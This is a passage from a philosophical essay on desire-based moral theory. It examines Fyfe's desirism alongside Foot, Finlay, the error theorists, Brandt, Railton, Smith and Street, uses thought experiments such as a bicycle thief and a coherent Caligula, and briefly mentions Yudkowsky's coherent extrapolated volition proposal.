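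Fyfe ended his 2012 post by promising to return to the question "Why should I be moral?" In *Dismissive Replies to "Why Should I Be Moral?"* (2009), Tilley divides replies into those that try to answer the question and those that dismiss it as spurious. Among the attempted answers, he finds the modest ones unsatisfying and the others unconvincing. Desirism allows only the modest answer that most people have reasons to be moral, though someone like Ben may have none. Horowitz objected under the 2012 post that a means-end "should" is irrelevant to morality, and Fyfe answered that there is no other kind of "should".

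### Foot on etiquette and villainy

The philosopher Philippa Foot had already defended a morality that gives some people no reason to obey it, in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). Immanuel Kant had distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do given what they want, from categorical ones, which apply whatever they want. Foot's example of a hypothetical imperative is advising a traveller to take a certain train because we think he is going home. If we learn he is going somewhere else, we withdraw the advice. In *Philippa Foot's Morality as Hypothetical Imperatives* (2016), Fyfe contrasts this with telling someone not to take money from a co-worker's desk. We don't withdraw that instruction when we learn that he dislikes the co-worker and wants the money for a television.

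Kant's followers inferred that moral judgements have a special authority. Foot noticed that rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to an invitation written in the third person, even from someone who thinks the rule is nonsense. Yet few people believe that etiquette gives everyone a reason to obey. So the fact that we don't withdraw "he should not take the money" is no evidence that he has a reason to leave it. According to Hauptli's (2013) notes on Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives", she thought moral rules still seem to have more force because we teach them differently.

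On this view, we can rightly call Ben a thief. Foot wrote that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is guilty of "villainy but not inconsistency". She also thought there was "an element of deception in the official line about morality", a phrase that *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020) takes up. The deception would be telling people like Ben that they are irrational.

Fyfe agrees with Foot that a thief may have no reason to stop stealing, but he also draws a distinction between theft and bad manners that the comparison with etiquette leaves out. A rule about answering invitations can survive long after anyone has a reason to keep it going, but by Fyfe's definition a moral prohibition cannot.

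Foot later gave up the 1972 view. The forum thread *Furthering Philippa Foot* quotes her later essay "Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?", where she explains that she had taken for granted that reasons must rest on an agent's desires. She came to think this assumption had caused her trouble. Fyfe still makes it, so anyone convinced by her second thoughts has a reason to doubt that part of his theory.

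Elizabeth Ventham's *Morality without Categoricity* (2023) defends a position close to Foot's earlier one. She thinks moral standards can be objective even though they give obligations only to agents with moral desires, much as a country's laws exist without applying to people who live elsewhere. Most people have such desires, which last even when other wants feel stronger. Her character Bren would rather stay at home with a cat asleep on her lap than take a crowded bus to a protest, but she still wants to help, which makes the decision hard. Most real thieves are probably more like Bren than like Ben, so they have a reason to return what they took, whether or not they act on it.

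Ventham accepts that the rare person with no moral desires has no moral obligations in the full sense, but she thinks we can still call such a person cruel or selfish. The philosopher Benjamin Kiesewetter finds it incoherent to criticise someone while accepting that he had sufficient reason for what he did. Ventham replies that we criticise a bird for being too loud and a painting for being boring, though neither had a reason to be otherwise. But blaming Ben seems different from complaining about a bird. Fyfe can explain the difference, since blame can change what people want and complaints have no effect on birds. This explains why the rest of us have a reason to blame Ben, but Kiesewetter was asking about Ben's reasons.

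### Finlay on the unstated end

Foot showed that "should" can apply to someone who doesn't care, but this leaves open what the word means in such cases. In *Oughts and ends*, Stephen Finlay (2008) proposes that "ought" always has the same basic meaning, which is easiest to see in predictions. "Kitty ought to be arriving soon" means roughly that, given the circumstances, her arriving soon is more likely than the relevant alternatives. If we add an end, we can use the same word to give advice. "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" is true if mingling is more likely to keep Max free than anything else he could do, so it is false if slipping out of the back door is a surer way to escape.

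Finlay's reading avoids a problem with sentences such as "If Max wants to evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd". If this is an ordinary conditional and Max does want to evade arrest, it follows that he ought, without qualification, to mingle with the crowd. By the same reasoning, a person who wanted to poison his children ought to use the most effective poison. For Finlay, the end is part of what "ought" means. Max ought to mingle relative to the end of evading arrest, and ought not to relative to the end of getting himself arrested. Neither statement implies that he ought to have either end.

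Moral statements usually don't mention an end, and Finlay regards them as rhetorical uses of the same "ought". A speaker who leaves the end out talks as though everyone shares it, which puts pressure on listeners who don't. "Ben ought to leave the bicycle" can be true relative to the end that people keep what they own, whatever Ben wants. He ought to take it relative to the end of getting home quickly. These statements don't conflict, and there is no "ought" independent of all ends that could decide between them.

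Finlay extended this account in his book *Confusion of Tongues* (2014). A review in The Philosophers' Magazine summarises his definition of "good" as, roughly, having properties that make a contribution to the relevant ends more likely, where the conversation determines which ends are relevant. In his own summary on a USC Dornsife page, Finlay claims that a single principle about how conversation works can explain why morality seems categorical.

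Finlay (2024), in *Beyond Normativity*, asks why so many philosophers remain unsatisfied. They want a word for the special kind of "ought" that nobody could dismiss, but each word they try, including "reason", "normative" and "fitting", also has an ordinary use. "Matters" does too, since keeping your queen matters for winning at chess even if winning at chess does not matter. Finlay thinks the ordinary uses are basic. He explains the special ones by distinguishing what a thought describes from the motivated perspective of someone who has it, and argues that metaethical theories go wrong when they reduce the two to one.

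In the bicycle example, this means Ana and Ben can both understand that the security of property requires leaving the bicycle. This motivates Ana because she cares about that end. Ben understands the same fact but isn't motivated by it, and no extra information would change that. Finlay's distinction may also explain why Horowitz and Fyfe made no progress. Fyfe described the relation between desires and their effects, while Horowitz was looking for the motivation that such a judgement gives someone who already cares.

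None of this gives Ben a reason to walk home. Foot, Finlay and Fyfe all offer ways to make true claims about what he ought to do while accepting that he may not care about it.

### Mackie and Joyce on moral authority

The philosophers J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce think that concession gives up too much. They are error theorists, who hold that ordinary moral talk rests on a mistake, because people who make moral judgements assume that morality has a kind of authority over people that nothing has.

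Joyce explains the missing authority with the example, described by Ventham, of a gladiator called Celadus. The rules of combat forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes. Celadus fights against his will, does not care about the rules, and would gain by throwing sand. A Roman spectator will still say that he ought not to. Joyce calls this "ought" weakly categorical, because it applies to Celadus whatever he wants but gives him no reason to comply. A strongly categorical "ought" would also give him a reason, or what Joyce calls "practical oomph". Joyce believes that moral talk depends on strongly categorical "oughts" and that there are none. On this view, an "ought" that Ben can ignore without any failure of reason is at most weakly categorical, like the rule against throwing sand.

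Fyfe answers this in a 2012 Atheist Ethicist post on the history of moral philosophy by changing the meaning of moral words. "Atom" originally meant something without parts. When scientists found that atoms have parts, they dropped that requirement from the definition and carried on with chemistry. Fyfe thinks we can likewise drop the idea of built-in authority from words such as "wrong" and keep the rest of their meaning.

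This has not worked for every word. When people stopped believing in magic, they did not conclude that witches were real but had no powers, because having powers was essential to being a witch. Whether "wrong" is more like "atom" or more like "witch" depends on how much of our moral practice would survive the change. Much of it would, since we could still accept excuses, demand care and condemn theft, but we would have to stop believing that a fully informed thief must have a reason to stop. When people argue with a thief, they usually appeal to something he might care about, such as how he would feel in the victim's place. This suggests that they rely less on pure authority than Joyce supposes. But they don't take back the verdict when the appeal fails, and many would probably insist that he has a reason even then.

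Mackie's own view is harder to classify. Fyfe argued on Atheist Ethicist (2016) that philosophers had misread Mackie for forty years. He traces the misreading to Simon Blackburn, who was puzzled that Mackie spent the first part of his *Ethics* arguing that all moral claims are false and then made several. Fyfe also points out, under the post on the theist's question, that Mackie thought "good" always refers to something like interests or wants, and accepted that something can objectively satisfy a desire. This supports Fyfe's relational use of the word. But in the same passage Mackie denies that such relations are objective value in his sense, and Finlay reads him as setting this ordinary use aside when he turns to the use that concerns moral philosophers.

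Fyfe and the error theorists agree about Ben's desires and their effects, and they agree that he has no reason to walk. They disagree about whether "wrong" is still the right word for what he does. This disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to keep using moral language, but settling it would not make Ben any more likely to leave the bicycle.

### Whether praise and reward change what people want

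If nothing said to Ben today will give him a reason, much depends on whether praise and blame could have changed what he wants for its own sake, and not only made him afraid of being caught.

Fyfe writes in *Obligations towards Children* that argument cannot make a child want to help others and can at most teach the child that helping is sometimes useful. He is confident that praise, habit and role models can make the child like helping. He finds a similar idea in John Stuart Mill, who thought that people may begin to do something for a reward and later come to want to do it for its own sake.

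In 2008, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested how rewards affect helping in 20-month-old children. An experimenter dropped things and could not reach them. According to *Why help others?*, a review of research on helping, children who helped received praise, a material reward, or neither. Those given a material reward were later less likely to help. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* reports a similar result from Ulber and colleagues, who found that three-year-olds shared less after they had been rewarded for sharing.

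The same article describes an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues that seems to show the opposite. More four- and five-year-olds helped when the experimenters promised them a reward. But a promised reward can get children to help without making them want to, the way wages get people to work. In the experiments where children helped less, the experimenters rewarded them for acts they had already done. One explanation, which psychologists call overjustification, is that these children came to see themselves as having helped for the reward and lost interest when there was no more to gain.

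Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan found the same pattern in a 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments. Their main measure was whether people returned to an activity in their own time when no reward was offered. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means that rewarded people did less of the activity than unrewarded people.

| What people received | Effect on free choice of the activity |
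|---|---|
| Reward for taking part | −0.40 |
| Reward for finishing the task | −0.36 |
| Reward for doing well | −0.28 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 |

Positive feedback also raised people's reported interest by 0.31. It tended to help children less than it helped college students, and tangible rewards tended to harm children more. These findings are awkward for Fyfe, who thinks childhood is the best time to teach right and wrong.

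These findings count against material rewards more than against praise, and they don't refute Mill. People already enjoyed most of the activities in the meta-analysis. Toddlers also seem to want to help before anyone rewards them. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, found that infants helped an unfamiliar adult whether or not they got a reward. The experiments therefore show that rewards can weaken a desire people already have. Mill claimed that rewards can lead to a desire where there was none, and an aversion to theft may be an example.

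The evidence for praise outside the laboratory is less direct. *Happily Unhelpful*, a 2018 study of toddlers' everyday helping, found that parents ranked praise among the main motives for helping, while being rewarded was a weaker predictor of how much children helped. *Happily Unhelpful* also suggests that because parents praise even very young children, one argument that early helping is unlearned is weaker. However, the study relies on parents' reports, which can't show whether praise makes children helpful or helpful children attract praise.

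None of these studies measured the effect of hearing other people praised or condemned, which matters most for Ben, and none tested punishment. Thayne, a reader of Fyfe's 2007 post, doubted that condemnation would work as Fyfe hoped, because a child scolded for taking something may learn to take things more carefully and grow up to steal whenever detection is unlikely. Thayne recommended showing the child how the victim suffers and talking about what would have been better. If that works, changing people's beliefs does more to shape their desires than Fyfe allows.

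Fyfe could accept Thayne's advice without changing what he means by "wrong", since any method that spreads the aversion would serve the same purpose. Freedman, commenting under *Answering the Theist's Moral Question*, leaves the choice of methods to psychology and other sciences and wishes moral debates spent more time on that choice. But if no method could strengthen anyone's aversion to theft, the aversion would not be malleable, and Fyfe's theory would have no grounds for calling theft wrong.

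## The view that the theory prescribes to any agent through idealised desires

Ben's actual desires give him no reason to leave Ana's bicycle alone, but a desire-based theory can appeal to the desires he would have if he were fully informed and had thought things through. If all agents' idealised desires converged, the theory could prescribe to Ben, to Harman's visitors from space and to any other agent whose desires can be idealised.

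Some philosophers look past actual desires for the more modest reason that people can want what would not benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. The marriage would not benefit her, because they are incompatible and it would be unhappy, but she does not know this. People can also fail to want what would benefit them. Someone who would love pineapple may have no desire for it because he has never tasted it.

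One could respond by dropping desires and saying that certain things are good for people whatever they want. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) explains why many philosophers resist this. If a person's good need not be connected to her motivations, it is unclear why she should take any interest in it. Idealised desires seem to correct her mistakes while keeping that connection.

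### Brandt's test by vivid information

The American philosopher Richard Brandt set out an early version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asks what would happen to a single desire if the person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind at moments when those facts could affect it. He calls this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he counts a desire as rational if it would survive the process and irrational if it would not. Suppose a man has feared all dogs since one bit him in childhood. If he kept picturing how the dogs he meets behave, his fear would probably fade, which would make it irrational by Brandt's test.

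Brandt wants only facts to influence the result. During the process, nobody may praise or blame the person, offer rewards, or describe the options in evaluative language. He therefore excludes the tools Fyfe relies on to change desires.

Brandt then asks what moral code people with such corrected desires would support for a society they expected to live in all their lives. On his proposal, an act is wrong if it violates the code that all of them would tend to support. For Brandt, a moral code consists largely of shared desires and aversions, along with dispositions to feel guilt and to disapprove of others. His question is therefore close to Fyfe's, which is what aversions people have reason to promote, except that Brandt asks only about people whose desires have been corrected.

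This correction does not help with Ben's secret theft. His desire to get home does not rest on a mistake, so vivid information would not remove it. He could also support a code against theft for his society and still take the bicycle.

People might also not all support the same code. A desire may survive Brandt's test because it is well founded or because it is deeply ingrained, and the test doesn't distinguish the two. Someone who remained selfish throughout might oppose a duty to help people who could never help him in return, while a kinder person would want that duty in the code.

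### Railton's informed adviser

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) draws on Brandt's work and imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with complete knowledge of his own body, psychology, history and circumstances. This improved person, A+, also makes no errors in choosing means to his ends. Unlike Brandt, Railton asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were about to be in A's position. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because A+'s situation is too different from A's. For example, A+ has no use for more information, but A may badly need some.

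His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a familiar glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear liquid would soon help him. Lonnie-Plus knows this, as well as how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids and what would happen if he went without them. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so they are good for Lonnie.

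Railton says that facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the available drinks make clear liquids good for him. Lonnie-Plus would recommend clear liquids because of these facts, but his opinion doesn't make them good for Lonnie. The same facts can also explain events. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and recovers. Both men do what they want, but Tad's wants match his interests better. If Lonnie tried clear liquids and felt better, he might come to want them the next time he fell ill.

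In *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016), Fyfe notes that the facts in the Lonnie example hold whatever Lonnie believes or wants to be the case. But desirism can explain the example without an adviser. Lonnie already wants to settle his stomach, and milk would not fulfil that desire, just as petrol would not satisfy the man who wanted a gin and tonic. Lonnie-Plus only corrects Lonnie's choice of means. To see whether an ideal adviser can tell people something new, we need a case in which the adviser recommends something for its own sake.

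Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio. He does not know that the radio is broadcasting only boring news or that a music festival is taking place near his apartment. Zhuang supposes that listening to music is good for David in itself and asks how we could tell that David's adviser would recommend the festival. If only the adviser can know, Zhuang thinks the theory relies on an unexplained personal desire and becomes circular. If we answer that David already loves music, then his good depends on his present state of mind, and the theory leaves out people who would love music but have never heard it. If we say that David would become a music lover once he was fully informed, it is unclear why an improved David's taste should matter to a David who feels nothing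 when he hears music.

Railton can answer the last of these worries. The facts that his adviser considers include the person's capacity to acquire new tastes. If David would come to love the music once he was standing in the crowd, that is already a fact about David as he sits by the radio. Railton could also reply that David's love of music is a psychological fact, which David or anyone else could be wrong about, and that his view needs no stronger kind of independence. But these replies tie the advice closely to David's psychology, so someone with a different psychology would get different advice.

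Railton does not assume that all people have the same interests, and he allows that some people may have interests in things the rest of us find repulsive. He therefore defines the morally right act as the one that is rational from a social point of view, rather than by what each person's adviser would say. This point of view counts the interests of everyone affected equally, under full and vivid information. It requires comparing the interests of different people, which Railton suggests doing by asking whether it would matter more to me to have one interest satisfied if I were Ana or another satisfied if I were Ben.

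He thinks such facts about right and wrong can influence history. If a society discounts the interests of one group, discontent may build even while everyone believes the society is just, and this may push its norms towards including that group. He does not claim that this always happens, and points out that plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

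Railton's standard applies to every agent, but it doesn't give every agent a reason to act. He illustrates this with the "sensible knave", a character from Hume who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave can admit that his attitude is unjust and ask why that should matter to him, without misunderstanding justice. Railton compares him to a man who has mixed up two old acquaintances and so holds contradictory beliefs about one of them. The man's beliefs are inconsistent even if he has no reason to spend time finding the contradiction. Similarly, Railton thinks it can be true that someone ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve none of that person's ends or interests.

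Railton therefore sides with Fyfe against Harman. He finds it odd to call Hitler evil while denying that Hitler ought not to have acted as he did. He also shares Fyfe's practical outlook, since he recommends changing the way we live so that people's actual ends more often give them reason to act morally. Neither claims to have a reason that would motivate the knave.

### Smith's requirement that everyone agree

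Michael Smith wanted to provide that reason. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that ordinary moral thought takes moral facts to give reasons to all agents, whatever they happen to want. He summarises his original proposal in a later paper: Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, describes what it takes for a desire to be immune to reasoned criticism. Roughly, the procedure is:

1. Correct the agent's beliefs about how to achieve things, so that they contain no ignorance or error.
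2. Have the agent vividly imagine different outcomes. If imagining an outcome would please the agent for its own sake, the agent should also be disposed to bring it about.
3. Adjust what the agent wants for its own sake until these desires are suitably general and form a coherent, unified set.
4. Check whether everyone who had completed the earlier steps would have the same desires. Only the desires they would all share show what is desirable.

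Like Railton, Smith treats the improved agent as an adviser. For example, a man might care only about having as much pleasure and as little pain as possible over his life. He would do best to eat an apple, but there is a chocolate in front of him, and he can resist it only by pinching himself hard. An ideal version of him would eat the apple without needing the pinch, but when advising the real man, he would take the pinch into account and might tell him to have the chocolate.

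The requirement of agreement distinguishes Smith's theory from Railton's account of a person's good. Two people can have coherent, well-informed desires and still want very different things. If those desires gave them their reasons, what is desirable would vary from person to person, and Smith thought this would make morality relative. Agreement among all actual people would not be enough for him. If they all wanted only that there be as much pleasure as possible, this would still be an accident, because there could have been people who wanted something else. Smith therefore required that every possible agent whose desires are immune to criticism want the same things.

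On the 1994 theory, if ideal agents would not converge in their desires, nothing is desirable and nobody has a normative reason, meaning a reason that justifies an act rather than merely explains it. The theory would then prescribe nothing to kind or cruel people, rather than prescribing kindness to the kind and cruelty to the cruel.

Smith was optimistic because he thought beliefs about what is desirable can change desires. People who argue about ethics revise their principles and their judgements about cases to fit each other, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. He expected that as religious influence declined and critical thinking improved, people would drop claims that the arguments did not support. Their beliefs about what is desirable would then become more alike, and so would their desires.

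### Whether one mind could know every life

We should ask whether an ideally informed agent makes sense before asking whether ideal agents would agree. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable. His main worry is that an adviser who compares whole lives needs to know what each is like from the inside, and having some of these experiences rules out having others.

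One of Sobel's examples is the life of an Amish person who has never known life outside the community. An adviser who had already lived in a city could join an Amish community, but she would experience it as someone who had given up the city. We could try to fix this by having her forget each life before she began the next, and restoring all her memories at the end. But someone who suddenly remembered hundreds of lives might be bewildered or even go mad, and it is hard to see why we should trust her preferences at that moment. Sobel also suggests that she might see her ordinary self as we see the prospect of severe brain damage. If so, she might think her ordinary self would be better off dead, which is poor advice for someone who is merely less informed.

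Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. What people can appreciate depends on their character as well as their information. A solemn, solitary man could read everything about the life of a comedian and still be unable to grasp what the comedian enjoys about it. If his idealised adviser stays solemn, she will not fully understand that life. If she changes enough to understand it, she may no longer be a version of him in any sense that matters, and he can ask why a stranger's preferences should determine what is good for him.

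Railton anticipated part of this difficulty. He concedes that giving people more information may disturb the interests we are trying to discover. He suggests that we can usually say how someone's desires would change if a few beliefs changed, and that we might reach the ideal adviser through a long series of such small steps. He admits that this works only if the order of the steps does not affect the result. Sobel's example suggests that it does, because a person who has already lived in a city would experience life among the Amish differently from one who has not.

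These objections matter little in cases like Lonnie's, because a person can learn that milk is bad for dehydration without living many different lives. They are more serious for Smith, because his claim that all ideal agents would agree is hard to evaluate if we can't say what an ideal agent would be like.

### Why full information and coherence

Another objection is that philosophers who choose the ideal conditions have already decided what is valuable. In *Desires, Whims and Values* (2003), Hubin describes a person who loves the taste of tripe, an animal's stomach lining. If she vividly pictured where it came from, she would be disgusted and never want to eat it again, but only out of squeamishness, since she has no principled objection to eating stomachs. Hubin thinks that her present desire gives her a reason to eat tripe and that her hypothetical disgust gives her no reason to avoid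 it. Vivid information would replace a desire that seems perfectly good with one that seems irrelevant.

Railton can deal with this case better than Brandt. By Brandt's test, the woman's desire for tripe is irrational because it would disappear. Railton's adviser might be disgusted herself, but she would know that the ordinary woman is not, and could want the woman to go on enjoying her dinner. Still, the adviser may keep some of her new attitudes when she considers what to want for her ordinary self. We could tell the adviser to set aside changes that are mere squeamishness and keep those that correct mistakes, but we would need a way to tell them apart without relying on our own view of what is worth wanting.

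The philosopher David Enoch raised the general problem of why anyone should idealise desires. We read a watch in good light because the light helps us find out the time, which does not depend on our reading. Someone who believes that values exist independently of desires can explain the preference for calm, well-informed judges in the same way. But if idealised desires make things valuable, the judges have no independent values to find out, and it is less clear why we should consult a person's calm and informed desires instead of the desires she has when she is frightened or drunk.

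The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she pictures it, and accurate information would show her what she is really choosing. We can think that her desires should concern the actual marriage without assuming that knowledge is valuable in itself. This is a good reason to require relevant information, but it doesn't support every condition philosophers have proposed. A man might want to visit every lighthouse in Wales and have no interest in lighthouses anywhere else, and he could know all about them and still feel no need for a more general desire. Smith concedes that some desires may not be open to criticism for lacking generality or unity. He insists that others are, but it is difficult to say which without making the sort of judgement the procedure was supposed to replace.

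Hubin thinks we can correct mistakes without imagining an ideal self. In one example, Gil wants the attention of Gwendolyn, who likes muscular men, so he wants to buy a bodybuilding course that doesn't actually work. Hubin separates Gil's basic desire for Gwendolyn's attention from his desire for the course, which depends on a false belief. Only the basic desire gives Gil reasons, and buying the course would not serve it. This is simpler than asking what a fully informed Gil would want, and it gives a sensible result. But Hubin holds that basic desires can't themselves be criticised as irrational, so his approach can't lead people with different basic desires to the same conclusion.

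### The ideally coherent Caligula

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard introduced an imaginary agent to test whether any appeal to idealised desires could prescribe to every agent. The agent is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants other people to suffer for its own sake. He makes no factual mistakes and has no conflicting desires. Vivid information about his victims' pain doesn't trouble him, because he wants them to suffer.

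Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would probably leave Caligula's cruelty unchanged. Railton's adviser would recommend more effective ways of causing pain, although Railton could still say that Caligula acts wrongly, since his victims' interests count from the social point of view. Smith's 1994 theory has the most serious problem, because if this Caligula is possible, ideal agents would not all share the desires of decent people, so nothing would be desirable for anyone.

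Followers of Kant deny that an ideally coherent Caligula could exist and think his reasoning must contain a hidden error. Many moral realists, who believe in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, accept that he could exist but say he is mistaken about what he ought to do. Sharon Street argues in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that he could exist and would have reason to torture people.

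Street makes it easier to accept that a coherent Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people by asking us to imagine him in detail. A human tyrant usually wants some people's affection or respect, and he has probably felt pity at least once. His cruelty is likely to conflict with other things he cares about, so he may well have a reason to stop. The coherent Caligula can have no such attachments. He would be more like an extraterrestrial than a wicked human being, and our confidence that torturers have reason to stop comes from our experience of human beings. Street also points out that his reasons are not ours, and that the rest of us have excellent reasons to lock him up.

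The title of her paper refers to an example by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he doesn't mind the thought of pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational even if the man had made no factual mistake. Street replies that the example is underdescribed. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. A desire-based theory can criticise this man because his plans defeat desires he will later have. If he remained indifferent throughout Tuesday, however, no later self would object, and it is much less obvious that he would be making a mistake. *Against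 a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues for a third reading of the case, so Street's treatment remains open to dispute.

Her treatment of Caligula is more persuasive about reasons than about wrongness. When we picture him with no trace of human sympathy, it becomes plausible that he has no reason not to torture people, but not that it is all right for him to do so. A desirist can accept that he has no such reason and still acts wrongly, as in the case of Ben's theft. Smith can't, since he holds that an act is wrong only if the agent has a reason not to do it.

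Street has also argued that realists are in a worse position than they think. If moral truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, and many different outlooks are coherent, it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the true one, like holding the winning ticket in a lottery. The comparison works only if every coherent outlook is about equally likely to be true. Realists can deny this, since we know how a lottery works but have no similar knowledge of where moral truths come from. They would still have to explain why our outlook is more likely to be true than Caligula's without relying on moral judgements that he rejects.

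People who hope to act on idealised desires also need a way to handle conflicts between them. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed giving a powerful AI the goal of working out what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed, so he called the standard "coherent extrapolated volition". He has also explained the word "right" in terms of a similar extrapolation of human values. Wei Dai objected in the 2011 exchange that even a single typical person's morality might not become coherent when extrapolated. On Yudkowsky's account, "right" would then refer to nothing, but Dai thought the word should still mean something in such a world. The objection also applies to Smith's 1994 theory, perhaps with more force, because Smith required agreement among all possible agents and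 Yudkowsky only among human beings. One could still use "right" wherever extrapolated wishes agree, but people most need guidance where they don't.

### Smith's argument from agency

Thirty years after *The Moral Problem*, Smith agreed with his critics that its argument for convergence had failed. He explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both reason excellently, and each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, judging acts by how much good they produce, while Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, judging them by principles that people could justify to one another.

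It would be circular to say that the ideal reasoner is the one who started from premises that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because on Smith's theory that truth depends on what ideal reasoners would agree about. In 1994 Smith suggested that some reasoners go wrong through group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not identify these faults without assuming which desires are correct. This failure is more troubling than the case of Caligula, because Shinger and Shcanlon are both decent people and the argument cannot show that even they would agree.

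Smith's new argument starts from an idea of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's rather than from anyone's moral opinions. The idea is that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite lives off a host, so a parasite that does this successfully is good as a parasite, whatever we think of it morally. Smith says that "agent" is also such a kind. An agent has desires, forms beliefs about how to satisfy them and acts on both. Agents can do this well or badly, and the best of them robustly do what they have normative reason to do, meaning that they would still do it if circumstances were different.

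He first considers a view in the tradition of Hume, on which an ideal agent has coherent desires, complete knowledge of means, and self-control. The self-control could be as ordinary as a disposition to pinch oneself whenever one is about to act against one's own best judgement. But even this agent can easily fail. His present desires may lead him to ruin plans that he will care about next year, and other people may stop him from getting what he wants. A Humean can stipulate that the agent's present and future desires fit together and that other people leave him alone. But the Humean can't criticise an agent whose desires don't fit together over time, because his view requires only that desires be coherent at a given moment.

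Smith proposes adding two desires to the description of an ideal agent. One is that all agents have the capacity to satisfy their desires and to learn how to do so. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of that capacity unless that person is interfering with others. He also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. They protect their own future plans and one another's, so they succeed more reliably than the agents that followers of Hume describe. Smith thinks we should prefer the theory on which ideal agents succeed more reliably, as long as it is no more complicated and needs nothing beyond ordinary natural facts.

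If the argument works, it restores a limited convergence among ideal agents. They would all want to help and not to interfere, and these desires give every agent capable of having normative reasons a reason to help and not to interfere. Beyond this, ideal agents can want different things, and Smith now says he was wrong to demand agreement about how to live. Ben would have a reason not to take the bicycle, even though none of his desires favours leaving it, because taking it interferes with Ana. Caligula would be coherent but defective as an agent.

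It is not clear why Caligula should accept this. Other people's reluctance to interfere with him would make him more successful, but his own reluctance to interfere with them would not. Ben was in the same position with the aversion to theft. Smith answers that Caligula's success is fragile, because in slightly different circumstances his victims might be stronger than he is. Caligula could reply that he should therefore acquire more power. Smith avoids this reply by judging ideal agents as members of a world in which everyone is ideal, but that step needs its own defence, since we don't usually think that a parasite is a better parasite because those around it are good ones.

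Even if Smith has the right standard for agents, Caligula may not care about meeting it. Enoch raises this objection against other attempts to derive morality from agency. He imagines someone who is happy to be a "shmagent", a being that acts much as agents do but doesn't care about the standards of agency. Defenders of these attempts often answer that Caligula cannot opt out of agency, since he is already acting and deliberating when he asks why he should care. That may show that he is an agent, but not that he has to aim at being a good one, just as an animal that lives off a host doesn't have to aim at being an excellent parasite.

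Smith postpones the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one and claims only that it is better than the Humean conception he considers. He also admits that the reasons to help and not to interfere are vague, and that his argument gives little guidance on how to weigh them against each other or against what a person simply wants to do. He thinks further philosophical argument could make them more precise and that societies would have to settle the rest by agreeing on rules. Shinger and Shcanlon could therefore keep disagreeing about how much of her income a rich person should give away.

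Fyfe starts with the desires that people have and works out what they have reason to promote. Smith instead works out which desires an ideal agent must have by asking what would make agents succeed, and he applies the result even to people who lack those desires. He still defines what is desirable in terms of an ideal agent's desires, but Caligula's reason to help does not depend on his actual desires. The prescription does not apply to every agent. Smith counts sharks, kangaroos and human infants as agents because their desires and beliefs explain what they do, but he denies that they have normative reasons, since they cannot understand that failing to act on a reason would leave them open to criticism.

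## What imagined societies can show about the theory

One coherent Caligula poses little threat to desirism, because nearly everyone else has reason to condemn him. The theory has more difficulty with cruel people who outnumber their victims. Critics of utilitarianism often use such a case, in which a thousand sadists would enjoy the torture of one child. If the right act is whatever produces the most pleasure, it seems the sadists should go ahead, since their combined pleasure could outweigh the child's pain. Readers who saw "utilitarianism" in the old name of Fyfe's theory assumed that it had the same problem, with desires in place of pleasures.

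### A knob that controls sadism

In *Right Actions and Modifying Desires* (2009), Fyfe replies by imagining a knob that controls how common and how strong a desire is. His example is the desire to rape, but the same reasoning applies to sadism. Turning the knob up means more desires must go unfulfilled. Either the sadists have nobody to torture, or they torture someone and thwart the desires of the victim and everyone who cares about the victim. With the knob at zero, there are no victims and no frustrated sadists. People therefore have reason to turn it down, which in practice means condemning sadism. A person with good desires would not want to torture the child, so torturing the child is wrong even if a thousand people want it.

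This argument counts only the desires that people fail to fulfil. It leaves out the thousand desires that are fulfilled if the sadists get their way, because Fyfe thinks fulfilment has no value in itself. In his comments under the post, he explains that if Ana wants to ride home, riding home has value for her, but getting what she wants has no further value. We therefore have no reason to create a desire just so that somebody can fulfil it. Someone who treated every fulfilled desire as a gain might leave the knob turned up, since the sadists' desires would not exist with the knob at zero.

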